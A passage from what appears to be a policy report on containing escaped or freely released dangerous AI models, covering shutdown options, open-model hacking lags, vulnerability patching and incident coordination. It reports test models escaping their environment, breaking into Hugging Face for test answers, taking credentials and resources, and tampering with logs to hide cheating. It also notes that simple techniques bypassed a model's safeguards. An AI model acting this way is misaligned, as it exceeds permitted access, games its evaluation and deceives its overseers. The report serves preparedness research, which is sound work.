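The explosions would have to be spaced out so the atmosphere could recover between them. Nobody can know how much equipment would fail without setting off a real pulse. A building with metal walls and no windows weakens the field about tenfold, and large data centres may have similar protection. The power grid is more exposed, so even if the system's chips survived, the pulse might cut off its electricity, along with everyone else's. CSIS's *High-Altitude Nuclear Explosions* notes that radiation from such explosions can also destroy satellites. Other nuclear powers would see what looked like the start of an American nuclear attack and might respond with their own weapons.

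Vermeer concludes that existing tools may not be effective against a system that has already spread worldwide. The specialised software seems the most promising, although nobody has built it, and the pulse may not be workable. A government could combine the measures, starting with the software, then restricting the internet, and keeping the pulse for an extreme emergency, but even this might fail.

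The study is preliminary and covers only the worst case. It leaves out local measures such as cutting power to a group of data centres, which Vermeer thinks would usually be better if responders knew where the system was. It also assumes that the United States has had no time to coordinate with other countries. Planning before a crisis could allow faster and less destructive joint responses. Its conclusion is therefore a poor guide to what responders could do in the first hours after an escape, while the system still depends on a few machines they can identify. It does suggest that they should act in those hours and not count on having a stronger option later.

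### Copies that nobody is running

Vermeer notes that every version of the internet shutdown would contain the system without eradicating it. A running copy uses electricity, keeps chips busy and usually sends traffic over a network, all of which investigators can look for. A dormant copy is a file on a drive and gives off none of these signs. If someone has encrypted it or split it into pieces, even a search of the drive may miss it.

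Backups make it harder to remove a rogue system from a company's servers. Companies copy their servers every night so that they can restore them after an attack. If a rogue system got onto a server three weeks before anyone noticed, the last 21 backups may all contain it, and restoring one of them would bring it back. Restoring an older backup would avoid this but lose three weeks of work. Often nobody will know for certain when the intrusion began, so nobody will be sure which backups are safe.

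Searching can reduce the number of dormant copies without showing that none remain. If the system had left files on 10,000 machines and inspectors found 99 percent of them, they would miss 100. The Conficker worm was still on almost a million machines after six years, even though defenders knew exactly what to look for and its author had abandoned it long before.

But a dormant copy can't restart itself. A person or a program scheduled on the machine has to launch it, and it needs enough hardware to run. For a model the size of Kimi K3, a file on an office computer is of little use until somebody or something moves it to a large server. At 1 gigabit per second, moving it takes about three and a half hours and sends 1.56 terabytes over a network, where an alert administrator might notice the traffic. After an incident, governments could therefore concentrate on the places with enough chips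 to run the model, and cloud companies could check new customers there more carefully for as long as necessary.

This stops working as models shrink. A 9-gigabyte model with the same abilities would transfer over the same connection in a little over a minute. It could also run on the gaming computer where someone had stored it, without using a network.

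## Is there time to harden targets before a dangerous capability is freely available?

Controls on chips and cloud companies do little once a dangerous model can run on an ordinary computer. The damage then depends mostly on which weaknesses the model's targets have already fixed. Defenders who get a new capability first have time to prepare before a similar model is free to download. This period is called the adaptation buffer, and researchers have measured its length for hacking.

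### How far open models trail

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tests both open and closed models on hacking. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from July 2026, matches each open model with the earlier closed model that did about as well.

One set of tests had 70 short tasks, ranging from ones a data analyst could manage to ones that required ten years' experience in security. GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026, performed about as well on these as Anthropic's Opus 4.6 from February, so it was four months behind. The other tests were simulated break-ins. One of them, The Last Ones, is a 32-step attack on a company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got only as far in that test as Opus 4.5, a model almost seven months older.

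AISI therefore puts the lag at four to seven months. It had measured a lag of six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025. It gives the simulated break-ins less weight because it has only a few of them. The real lag may be slightly shorter because AISI did not tune the open models for the tests.

The open models were also cheaper to use. On tasks that both models solved every time, DeepSeek's V4-Pro cost 28 cents a task and Opus 4.5 cost $12.50. An attacker who waits a few months gets the older capability and can afford many more attempts.

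Defenders with the newest models do keep an advantage. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* (2026) reports AISI's estimate from February that the length of hacking task the best models can reliably complete was doubling every 4.7 months. At that pace, a six-month lag means:

2^(6 ÷ 4.7) ≈ 2.4

The longest tasks the open model can handle are less than half as long as those the best closed model can handle. But a hospital that has changed nothing in six months doesn't benefit from someone else having a better model.

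### The joint test of Kimi K3

In July 2026 AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested Kimi K3 shortly before Moonshot published the weights. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) covers two tests, ExploitBench and The Last Ones. ExploitBench gives a model 41 known flaws in the part of Chrome that runs websites' code. It awards points for each stage the model reaches, from crashing the software to running any code on the victim's machine. The exact ExploitBench scores below come from The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

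| Result | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Leading US models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 24.4% | 32.2% | 76.2% |
| Flaws turned into full control | 0 of 41 | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 |
| Average step reached in the network attack | 11 of 32 | 17 of 32 | 28.5 of 32 |
| Complete network attacks | None | 1 of 10 | 6 or 7 of 10 for the best |

Kimi K3 was the strongest open model yet, but it was still far behind the closed models. The comparison somewhat overstates how much the closed models would help an attacker, because the testers had switched off those models' safeguards. Kimi K3's safeguards did not hinder the tests.

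One success in ten is more worrying than it looks because software can try again. If each attempt has a 10 percent chance of success, seven attempts give a better than even chance of at least one success. But ten runs are too few to estimate the rate precisely, and the true figure could be below 1 percent or above 40 percent. The simulated network was also an easy target because its designers had deliberately included an attack route, nobody was defending it, and the model started with access to the network.

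The Decoder offers a possible reason for the gap. The White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, has accused Moonshot of training Kimi K3 on the outputs of Anthropic's Fable. Anthropic blocks advanced hacking requests, so copied outputs would contain little about hacking. This explanation is a guess about how one company trained one model, but if it is right, safeguards on closed models may lengthen the buffer even against developers who copy them.

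### How long Mythos stayed ahead

When Anthropic (2026) announced Mythos Preview on 7 April, it judged that the model was better than all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting software flaws, and it withheld the model from the public for that reason. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), published in early June, predicted that many other companies would have similar models within 6 to 12 months.

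Z.ai launched GLM-5.3 in August. Late that month, more than 100 companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed an open letter warning that organisations had only months to prepare (Axios, *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning*, 2026). About a month later, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues wrote for Anthropic that models comparable to Mythos Preview "have now arrived" (*GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, 2026). The researchers bypassed GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64 to 100 percent of attempts using simple techniques.

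By that account the buffer lasted between four and five months. Other testers put GLM-5.3 in slightly different places:

- Anthropic found that it built a working attack in 12 percent of attempts, against 14 percent for Mythos, according to The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*.
- The US government's testers estimated that it was about four months behind the leading American systems.
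- Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, places it six to seven months behind on an index that Epoch AI compiles from several tests.
- The security firm Irregular saw it complete 3 of 13 long attack scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra completed 9 of 10 in a similar but not identical assessment.

Anthropic sells a competing product and had predicted this outcome, so its figure deserves the most suspicion. But the disagreement fits a pattern in AISI's results, where open models catch up sooner at exploiting a single flaw than at carrying out a whole attack. Software maintainers should plan for about four months, while defenders of large networks may have six or seven.

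The closed models have improved since then. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, reports that both OpenAI models broke into AISI's hardest simulated network in every completed run. Unlike The Last Ones, that network had strong security settings and no deliberate way in. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) gives GPT-6.2 Astra's median time as 15.4 hours, at a cost of $168. It also lists the test's limits: nobody was watching the network for intruders, one important Windows protection was off, and a misconfigured router gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended.

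If open models stay four to seven months behind, one that can do this will be available between April and July 2027, or sooner if the lag is measured from the day OpenAI released its models. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre has told organisations to revisit their risk assessments, though it doesn't think the test proves that AI can reliably break into any well-defended company.

Some attackers don't wait for an open model. Hackers used models made by Anthropic, Moonshot and SpaceXSI to help automate attacks on 400 financial institutions in Latin America, according to Mother Jones' *AI helped find a critical bug affecting huge swathes of the internet* (2026). They got around some safeguards by presenting the targets as harmless test systems. The measured lag is therefore the longest warning defenders can count on.

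### Fifty-nine days of warning in 2017

The closest precedent for a dangerous capability getting out involved ordinary software. In August 2016 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers announced that it had stolen hacking tools from the US National Security Agency (NSA). One of these, EternalBlue, exploited a flaw in Windows file sharing to let an attacker take over a machine across a network without the user clicking on anything. The NSA had reportedly used the tool for years, and told Microsoft about the flaw only after learning of the theft.

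| Date in 2017 | What happened | Days since the patch |
|---|---|---|
| 14 March | Microsoft published a patch for supported versions of Windows | 0 |
| 14 April | The Shadow Brokers published EternalBlue | 31 |
| 12 May | The WannaCry worm began to spread | 59 |
| 27 June | The NotPetya attack began | 105 |

WannaCry encrypted a computer's files, demanded a ransom, and used EternalBlue to copy itself to other machines. Within days it had infected more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries.

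That was a small fraction of the hundreds of millions of computers running Windows, in large part because of the patch. Computers that installed updates automatically had been safe for weeks. Luck also helped. On the first afternoon, a British researcher, Marcus Hutchins, noticed that the worm tried to contact an unregistered web address. He registered it, and most new copies stopped running because their author had written them to quit if the address answered.

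Most victims were organisations that had access to the patch but hadn't installed it. About 98 percent of the infected computers that the security company Kaspersky saw were running Windows 7, which Microsoft had patched on the first day. England's health service had alerted its hospitals to the patch on 17 March and 28 April. WannaCry still disrupted at least 80 of the 236 hospital trusts, according to Britain's National Audit Office, and the health service cancelled an estimated 19,000 appointments.

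Hospitals had practical reasons to delay updates. A scanner may run on a version of Windows that only its manufacturer is allowed to update, and restarting a ward's computers interrupts care. Some machines still used Windows XP, which Microsoft had stopped supporting in 2014. Microsoft released a free patch for XP only after WannaCry had started.

NotPetya came more than six weeks later, after worldwide news coverage of the danger. The attackers, whom the American and British governments identified as Russian military intelligence, hid it in an update to accounting software that many firms in Ukraine used. It spread with EternalBlue but also stole passwords from each computer it reached, so it could move from one unpatched machine to fully patched ones. The shipping company Maersk had to reinstall 4,000 servers and 45,000 computers. The White House put the total damage at more than $10 billion.

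So 59 days of warning protected most people but did not protect many of the organisations whose failure did the most harm. This was an easy case because defenders had only one flaw to deal with, knew exactly what it was, and already had a repair written by a very large company. A new AI model may instead find thousands of flaws in software that volunteers maintain.

### How much defenders can fix in six months

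A simple model helps to see how the buffer and the speed of repair work together. Suppose defenders always take the same time to fix half of whatever flaws remain. Then:

share still open = 0.5^(length of buffer ÷ time to fix half)

If defenders have six months before the open model appears and fix half of the remaining flaws every three months, 25 percent of the flaws will be left when it is released. If they need twelve months to fix half, about 71 percent will be left.

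| Buffer | Half fixed every 3 months | Half fixed every 12 months |
|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 40% still open | 79% still open |
| 6 months | 25% | 71% |
| 7 months | 20% | 67% |
| 10 months | 10% | 56% |

The lag has shrunk since 2025, which hurts fast defenders most in relative terms. A drop from ten months to four leaves them with four times as many open flaws, while slow defenders are badly exposed either way. The formula depends only on the ratio of repair time to lag, so halving the repair time helps exactly as much as doubling the lag.

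Three months may sound realistic for installing patches, but installation is only the last of several steps. Suppose it takes one month to find and check a flaw and three months for the software's maintainers to write and release a patch. Only two months of a six-month buffer remain for installation:

0.5^(2 ÷ 3) ≈ 63% still without the patch

These figures treat all flaws alike, which is too pessimistic if defenders start with the few that attackers are likely to use.

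### What Glasswing found and what got fixed

Project Glasswing was an attempt to use the buffer well. Anthropic started with about 50 partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and in June added about 150 more, many of them in power, water and health care. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that in the first weeks the partners found more than 10,000 serious flaws in their own software. The internet company Cloudflare found 2,000 flaws, 400 of them serious. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox, over ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with an older model.

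Companies that own their code can move quickly. In three weeks, customers of another Anthropic product used a less capable, publicly available model to patch more than 2,100 flaws. Anthropic gave no total for fixes to the partners' 10,000 flaws, so outsiders can't tell how well the best-equipped defenders did.

For open-source software there is a running count. Anthropic (2026) maintains a public dashboard of the flaws that its models have found there, which stood as follows on 2 November:

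| Stage | Number of flaws |
|---|---|
| Candidates found by the models | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers, some without outside review | 5,087 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 |
| Patched | 629 |

Almost seven months after the launch, and more than two months after GLM-5.3 appeared, maintainers had patched 12 percent of the flaws reported to them. In mid-June the dashboard had listed 1,596 reports and 97 patches, by the count in Atlantic Council's *New AI models are pushing open-source security to its limits*. Over the roughly 20 weeks in between:

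new reports: (5,087 − 1,596) ÷ 20 ≈ 175 a week

new patches: (629 − 97) ÷ 20 ≈ 27 a week

At 27 a week, maintainers would need more than three years to clear the 4,458 outstanding reports, even if no more arrived. Most of the candidates have not reached maintainers yet because people have to check each one first.

In May Anthropic said its count was probably missing some patches, since maintainers can repair a flaw without announcing it. In November it lowered several totals after finding that many reports were duplicates (*About this dashboard*, 2026). The totals also mix trivial flaws with serious ones. People checked 1,752 of the flaws that Mythos had rated serious by May and found that 1,587 were real but only 1,094 were serious.

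The security expert Bruce Schneier is more sceptical. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (2026), he calls the project a fantastic publicity move, denies that Mythos is better than other models at finding flaws, and objects that the public has to take Anthropic's word for the results. Anthropic has since published a hash of each finding, so that when it eventually releases the details, anyone can confirm that it hasn't changed them. Outsiders can't judge the unpublished findings until then. Schneier and Anthropic do agree that the number of patches is low.

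An unpatched flaw is more dangerous if other people can find it, and recent experience suggests they can. The Decoder's *AI turns patches into working exploits in 30 minutes* describes how the researcher Himanshu Anand reported a serious flaw in an online shop and learned that ten people had reported it before him within six weeks. People using similar models on the same code tend to find the same things, so anyone who runs GLM-5.3 on a project can probably find reported flaws that its maintainers haven't fixed yet.

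### When the fix itself gives the flaw away

Once a patch is public, attackers can study it and try to build an exploit before users install it. Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026), in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, tested whether GLM-5.3 could do this with Firefox. Mozilla puts fixes into its public code before they reach users in the next update. The researchers gave the model the code available on the day of each release and up to 48 hours to build a web page that would steal a file from anyone who visited it.

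It succeeded against all six versions released between 17 September and 26 October, at about $1,000 each. The fastest attempt took 12 hours. Ament and colleagues had spent more than $100,000 on preparation, which a real attacker might do for less or not need. Attacks on the most recent versions also relied on a second, unpublished flaw, which Mozilla patched after the researchers reported it. Similar attempts on Google's Chrome failed, although the researchers spent about as much on them.

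Firefox and Chrome now update every week, which is very fast by 2017 standards but still slower than 12 hours. Ament and colleagues suggest keeping fixes private until they are ready to release. They also expect stronger open models to do better, and name Kimi K3.1 Pro. Moonshot removed some hacking material from that model's training.

In October 2026, defenders were racing to harden live systems. The programming language PHP runs about 70 percent of the websites whose language outsiders can identify. Researchers had known for decades about a type of flaw in PHP that seemed too hard to exploit, but in August several teams using new AI models found a way to do it. The maintainers planned to announce the problem on 20 October and release the patch the next day, so that website owners would be ready to install it.

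The plan broke down within hours. Someone accidentally released a video that showed the flaw in use, and others worked out the details from it, according to Hindustan Times' *Is the internet still safe?*. A security company then published its own version of the fix six hours early. As thezvi (2026) relates in *The Hackening*, Amazon reported that some attackers had been exploiting the flaw since 17 October, four days before the patch, whereas WannaCry came 59 days after the patch for the flaw it used.

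Governments told website owners to go offline until they could install the fix, and several official sites in Europe did. Cloudflare detected millions of attempts to exploit the flaws, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #84*. Volunteers did much of the patching, and the first patch didn't cover older versions of PHP, according to Sundararajan's *Black October*. Those older versions are comparable to the hospitals' Windows XP machines.

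### Did the buffer make a difference?

Nathan Lambert, who writes about open models, doubts that withholding Mythos achieved much. He argued in early October that the world would have been "more or less fine" if the weights had leaked in April. GLM-5.3 had by then been available for over a month, with little public evidence of new harm. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026), written after the PHP emergency, he mostly stands by this view but admits he is nervous about it. He points out that a flaw is only one step in an attack. Someone who can exploit Firefox, for example, still has to get people to visit the malicious page.

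Lambert is right that the worst predictions haven't come true so far. But by September, Mozilla, Microsoft and the other partners had spent months repairing their most important software with Mythos' help. A leak in April would have given attackers the model before any of that work, so we can't judge from a quiet September how much harm it would have done. The mild aftermath of GLM-5.3 is as consistent with the buffer having worked as with Lambert's view.

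The evidence from October is also inconclusive. Teams working for defenders found the PHP flaws with closed models, and nobody has shown how much of that month's hacking relied on open ones. The clearest benefit of the buffer was that organisations that already had good security teams made repairs, and the 59-day buffer in 2017 had roughly the same effect.

### Weaknesses in cryptography

Some repairs take more than a few months however fast people work. On 5 December 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic announced that researchers at each company, while testing unreleased models, had found weaknesses in cryptographic methods that internet security relies on. The weaknesses are mathematical, so patching one program can't remove them, and everyone who uses the affected methods has to switch to others.

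Replacements already exist in the post-quantum standards, which NIST chose to withstand future quantum computers. The companies say the weaknesses don't affect these standards and that the public faces no immediate threat. But the NSA had warned that week of a "significant threat" to systems that protect sensitive information, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic rush to tighten AI safeguards after finding cryptography flaws*.

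OpenAI and Anthropic had planned to change over their own systems several years from now, but they now intend to finish in the first half of 2027, with the most critical systems done earlier. They are two of the most technically capable companies in the world and knew about the problem before anyone else, yet they still need up to seven months, which is the entire buffer that AISI measured. NIST's 2024 draft timetable had given everyone else until 2035.

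The buffer should be longer in this case, because it began before the companies released the models. They have also restricted access to the findings and aren't publishing their methods. That delays other people only until another laboratory's model finds the same weaknesses, and the companies warn that laboratories outside the United States are doing research too. Switching to new cryptography also can't protect messages that someone has already recorded. An eavesdropper who saved encrypted traffic in 2025 and learns how to break the old method in 2028 can read that traffic even if everyone switched in 2027.

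### Hardening against biological attacks

Nobody has published a comparable measurement of the lag for biology, and AISI cautions against applying its hacking results to anything else. If the buffer for biology had begun by 2025, as Toner thought, and open models trailed by as little in biology as in hacking, the buffer would have run out by early 2026. Three kinds of defence could reduce the danger, but all were unfinished then.

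The first is screening orders for synthetic DNA. Laboratories routinely buy DNA from companies that make it to order. Many of these companies compare each order with a database of dangerous sequences and check that the customer is legitimate. Members of the main industry group, the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, say they account for about 80 percent of the world's capacity. An attacker would look for a seller in the other 20 percent, so the share of attackers that screening stops could be lower than 80 percent.

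Most governments have left screening of DNA orders voluntary. The United States planned in 2024 to require federally funded scientists to buy only from companies that screen. In May 2025 a new administration ordered a revised version within 90 days, but the deadline passed without one. Britain issued voluntary guidance in October 2024, and the European Commission proposed binding rules in December 2025. Screening software can improve quickly. After Microsoft researchers showed that AI-designed proteins could slip past it, suppliers updated the software to catch about 97 percent of the designs most likely to work. The update was close to an ordinary software patch, and a small number of suppliers could install it for most of the industry.

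The second defence is surveillance, which can give health officials more time before an outbreak becomes large, though it can't prevent an attack. Many countries began testing sewage for the COVID-19 virus in 2020 and have kept some of those programmes running. Most test for a short list of known diseases. Sequencing all the genetic material in a sample could reveal a new pathogen, but it costs more, and only a few sites do it regularly.

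Vaccines and treatments take longest. Scientists published the genome of the COVID-19 virus in January 2020, and Britain gave the first vaccination outside a trial on 8 December, about eleven months later. That was a record, but still longer than any estimate of the open-model lag. The international vaccine fund CEPI wants to cut the time to 100 days, which would fit inside a four-month buffer, but the 100 days start when scientists have identified the pathogen. During the buffer, they would know only that a model could help somebody make a pathogen, not which one. Support for the fastest method has also weakened. In August 2025, the US health department cancelled about $500 million of projects on mRNA vaccines, the type that reached patients first in 2020.

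Masks, air filters and other protective equipment can protect people even when the pathogen is unknown. A government could buy reusable respirators for hospital and power station workers within months and store them for years. A health ministry could more plausibly complete this stockpile than any other measure on this list between the announcement of a dangerous model and the release of a similar open model.

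## Would companies and governments act together in time?

Companies and governments have to cooperate within days to take a model off hosting sites, shut down its users' servers and patch the flaws it can find. OpenAI and Hugging Face had some unplanned practice in July 2026, when AI models that OpenAI was testing got out of their test environment and broke into Hugging Face to look for the test's answers. The test measured hacking ability, and OpenAI had switched off some of the models' usual safeguards to see what they could do.

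### Nine days to find the source

| July 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 8 | The models get onto the internet and start looking for material on Hugging Face |
| 11 | They get into Hugging Face's systems |
| 13 | Hugging Face has cut them off |
| 16 | Hugging Face publishes an account of the attack without knowing who was behind it |
| 17 | OpenAI, as a customer, asks Hugging Face whether the attack affected its data |
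| 19 | A security alert at OpenAI flags unusual activity on its own systems |
| 20 | The companies realise that they are investigating the same incident |
| 21 | OpenAI announces that its models were responsible |
| 23 | OpenAI's staff report that they have shut down the models and locked the weights |

Fortune (2026) gives 13 July as the end of the attack. The other dates come from OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and its accompanying technical report.

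The companies found the connection partly by luck. OpenAI's investigators came across Hugging Face login credentials among files the models had saved, and asked Hugging Face to cancel them. Hugging Face replied that it had already cancelled some of them after a break-in at the company. Willison, in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, identifies this exchange as the moment OpenAI understood what had happened.

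Hugging Face's investigation also found the name of an OpenAI server. If the companies had compared evidence when they were in touch on 17 July, they might have found the source three days sooner. The models were still active inside OpenAI then, and on 19 July they gained administrator control of part of its research systems. Hugging Face had protected itself, but only OpenAI could stop the models.

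### What helped the responders

Hugging Face noticed the break-in by using AI to sort real threats from the thousands of harmless events its security systems record each day. Its staff then had AI agents analyse a log of more than 17,000 of the attacker's actions. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that this analysis took hours instead of days.

Hugging Face's response is good evidence for hardening, because the company closed the flaws, rebuilt the affected machines and cancelled the stolen credentials without knowing which model was attacking it. It still took two days to end the attack after detecting it, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face*. The break-in began on a Saturday, and the company has since changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches somebody within minutes on any day.

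Both companies also disclosed quickly. Hugging Face published its account three days after the attack ended, while it was still working out whether the attacker had taken any customers' data. OpenAI announced its part a day after finding the link. The companies then investigated together, and OpenAI contacted the owners of four accounts on other services that its models had used (OpenAI, 2026, 28 July update). The owners may have had no other way of finding out that their accounts had been used.

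Safeguards on hosted models hindered Hugging Face's analysis of the attack. Staff first tried leading commercial models, which refused because the log was full of real attack commands. They switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model they could run on their own machines, which also kept the stolen credentials in-house. OpenAI later accepted Hugging Face into a programme that gives trusted defenders fuller access to its models, though this access would have been more useful a week earlier.

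### Warnings that nobody acted on

The people who could have stopped the models had several chances to do so before the break-in at Hugging Face. In late May, an OpenAI team saw an AI agent accessing the internet without permission. On 27 June, two weeks before the break-in, a monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity. Staff traced it to the same hacking test but advised that the test didn't need to stop.

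The models' activity then caused an outage on 4 July. OpenAI's security team repaired the damage and closed the flaws it had found, and testing resumed on 7 July. The people who led the repair didn't know the significance of what their colleagues had seen in May.

OpenAI now monitors such tests with software that reads the models' written reasoning. The company estimates that this software would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. That estimate is probably too optimistic, because OpenAI improved the software after learning what to look for.

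Outsiders can check only part of this history. OpenAI invited two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to investigate but, according to Fortune, asked them to look only at events between 7 and 13 July, which leaves out the warnings in May and June.

OpenAI has also written clearer rules on who can stop a test and who can approve restarting it. After the most severe alerts, staff must pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. Under this rule, staff on 27 June would have needed a reason to continue the test rather than a reason to stop it, provided that somebody had classed the alert as severe.

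### Why a released model would be harder

The weights stayed on OpenAI's machines throughout, so one company could end the incident by shutting down its own computers. OpenAI encrypted the main model's weights and restricted access to them. But on 29 July, six days after staff had reported the job finished, it found one more saved version from the same family of models still in use.

If the model had been open-weight, Hugging Face could still have cut off the intruders on 13 July. But someone with another copy could have attacked again the next day from different machines, and Hugging Face would have had no company like OpenAI to contact that controlled the model.

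The politics were also unusually easy. Hugging Face had reported the attack to the police before it knew the source, but after OpenAI's announcement its chief executive, Clement Delangue, said he strongly believed there was "no malicious intent", according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. Schneier (2026), in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*, thinks the attack would have caused an international crisis if the same model had come from a Chinese company.

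Schneier also asks why prosecutors haven't charged OpenAI under American computer crime law. By late August, Alabama's attorney general had subpoenaed the company and other states had asked it to preserve documents, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*. Victims deserve an investigation, but a company that expects one may hesitate to admit that its model was responsible. This could matter again soon, since Anthropic and Meta have both said their models hacked real systems during testing.

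### What RAND's exercises revealed

A year before the break-in, Somani and colleagues had recommended some of the changes OpenAI later made. They found that AI companies had no consistent approach to escalating a risk, and wanted developers to write clear procedures and practise them regularly. They also recommended that governments consider mandatory incident reporting, protect employees who raise concerns and agree on a definition of loss of control. Their recommendations mostly cover preparation, and governments would still have to decide which office does what during an emergency.

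RAND also watched people try to manage such an emergency. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four "Day After AGI" exercises held over two months starting in spring 2025. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, roughly means AI that can match people at any intellectual task. In each two-hour exercise, 11 to 14 participants played senior US officials who had to advise the president.

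In the first round, a cyberattack on vehicles, robots, and water and power systems has killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knows who is responsible. In the second, set a week later, investigators have traced the attack to AI agents that no one controls. The agents have spread around the world and begun taking over factories.

Participants struggled most with attribution, because their response depended on who was behind the attack, and the United States could hardly mobilise against China while asking for its help. If China had launched the attack, they wanted to prepare for a military confrontation. If terrorists had done it, they wanted a broad coalition that included China. If the AI agents were acting alone, they wanted China's help immediately to lock down networks.

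The game's designers told participants who was behind the attack after a week. In July 2026, finding out who was responsible took nine days, even though the break-in was far smaller and the company responsible came forward by itself. An attacker using an open-weight model would try to hide, so officials would probably have to make their first decisions without knowing who the attacker was. Participants identified some steps that would make sense whoever was responsible, such as isolating data centres that might be compromised and strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure.

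They also wanted to shut down only the affected machines, but they didn't know which machines were vulnerable or how much harm a shutdown would do. To decide what to protect, they fell back on the government's existing categories of critical infrastructure, which are too broad to use for deciding what to unplug. They thought the government would be poorly able to carry out a targeted shutdown because it would need help from the companies, some of them foreign, that make and run the machines.

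Communication was another problem. One group pointed out that the AI agents might have compromised the networks officials would use to coordinate. Two groups discussed what to tell the public and couldn't agree on whether civilians should destroy dangerous machines themselves. All four groups wanted a communication channel with China set up in advance.

Of the 50 participants, 17 were current or former government officials and the rest were analysts, so the companies that would have to switch systems off had no chance to practise or to explain what they could and couldn't do. The scenario also began after the attack had spread across the country, when the easiest measures were no longer available. These exercises are good evidence that officials lack a plan, but they can't show whether a plan would work. Smith and colleagues intend to give future participants ready-made playbooks and ask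 them to find the faults.

### Agreeing on how serious an incident is

People in different organisations could respond more consistently if they used the same scale. Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* adapts a method that intelligence agencies use to warn of attacks. It names seven warning signs, including deception, attempts to avoid shutdown, unauthorised acquisition of resources and competent pursuit of the wrong goal. The level of warning depends on where and how often these signs appear:

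| Level | Situation |
|---|---|
| 0 | No warning signs |
| 1 | Signs only in research or controlled tests |
| 2 | Isolated incidents in real use, or several research findings of the same sign |
| 3 | Several incidents in real use with a consistent pattern |
| 4 | Widespread incidents, at least three signs in one case, strategic concealment and measurable harm |
| 5 | Controls have failed, corrections don't work and harm is occurring at scale |

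The Hugging Face break-in is hard to place on this scale. It began in a controlled test, which suggests level 1. But the models took credentials and computing resources without permission, and pursued test answers at the expense of what OpenAI wanted. OpenAI also found that they had sometimes tampered with logs to hide their cheating. These three signs, along with measurable harm to another company, suggest level 4. Two officials could read the same facts and disagree by three levels unless the scale's users agree beforehand which criteria take priority.

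The scale also covers only loss of control. Criminals could do enormous damage with an open-weight model that has been stripped of its safeguards and obeys them, and the warning level would remain at 0. Governments would need another set of triggers for misuse, based on factors such as what a model can do and how many people have it.

### Using China's emergency system

China has gone further than most countries in treating AI as a possible cause of national emergencies. Its 2025 National Emergency Response Plan puts AI security incidents on the same list as earthquakes and infectious diseases. Zhang, Kodama and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*, propose building on the system that Chinese officials already use for such disasters. It has four phases:

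- prevention and preparedness
- monitoring and early warning
- response and rescue
- recovery and reconstruction

A national standards committee, TC260, applied these phases to generative AI in guidelines issued in September 2025. The guidelines sort incidents into ten types and four levels of severity. An established system helps in a crisis because officials already know their responsibilities and the chain of command.

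Zhang and colleagues want China to add frontier safety policies, in which developers commit in advance to specific safeguards if tests show that a model has a specific dangerous ability. Many leading American companies already have such policies. The proposal mainly strengthens the first two phases, and Zhang and colleagues say they are more interested in prevention than in emergency response.

So the proposal would do little about a model that is already out. TC260's guidelines cover the response phase, but they are addressed to companies that provide AI services, not to a stranger running a downloaded copy. The proposal could still do a great deal to protect people in other countries, because many of the strongest open-weight models come from China and a Chinese rule could require developers to test for catastrophic risks before publishing.

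### What a recall order could mean in Europe

The European Union has the clearest legal power to act against a general-purpose AI model. Under *Article 93* of the EU's AI Act, the European Commission may request that a provider restrict a model's availability, withdraw it or recall it. The Commission can first hold a structured dialogue with the provider. If the provider offers to fix the problem, the Commission can make its commitments legally binding, as Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* explains. The Commission has been able to enforce these rules since 2 August 2026, with fines of up to 3 percent of a provider's worldwide annual turnover.

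A provider that hosts its model can obey by cutting off European users. If it has published the weights, it can take down its own download page, stop offering the model as a service and ask known business customers to delete their copies. The Act defines the recall of an AI system as a measure that aims to get the system back or disable it. If the Commission treats models the same way, a provider could comply by making a serious attempt at recall, even though most copies would survive.

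The Commission's power also depends on the provider having something to lose in Europe. A company with large European sales will take a fine seriously, but the Commission may not even be able to contact an anonymous group that publishes a modified model.

Governments may also act too slowly. Under European Commission guidance, dialogue is the "first tool of choice", and formal powers are available if it isn't enough. The EU spent months seeking access to Anthropic's Mythos model before the company agreed to share it in June, according to The Next Web. An open model with similar hacking ability appeared in August. The Commission didn't yet have its enforcement powers while it was seeking access, so it might be faster now. But an order against an American company would be politically risky, since President Trump threatened the EU with tariffs after it fined Google in July.

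### Who has to report an incident, and when

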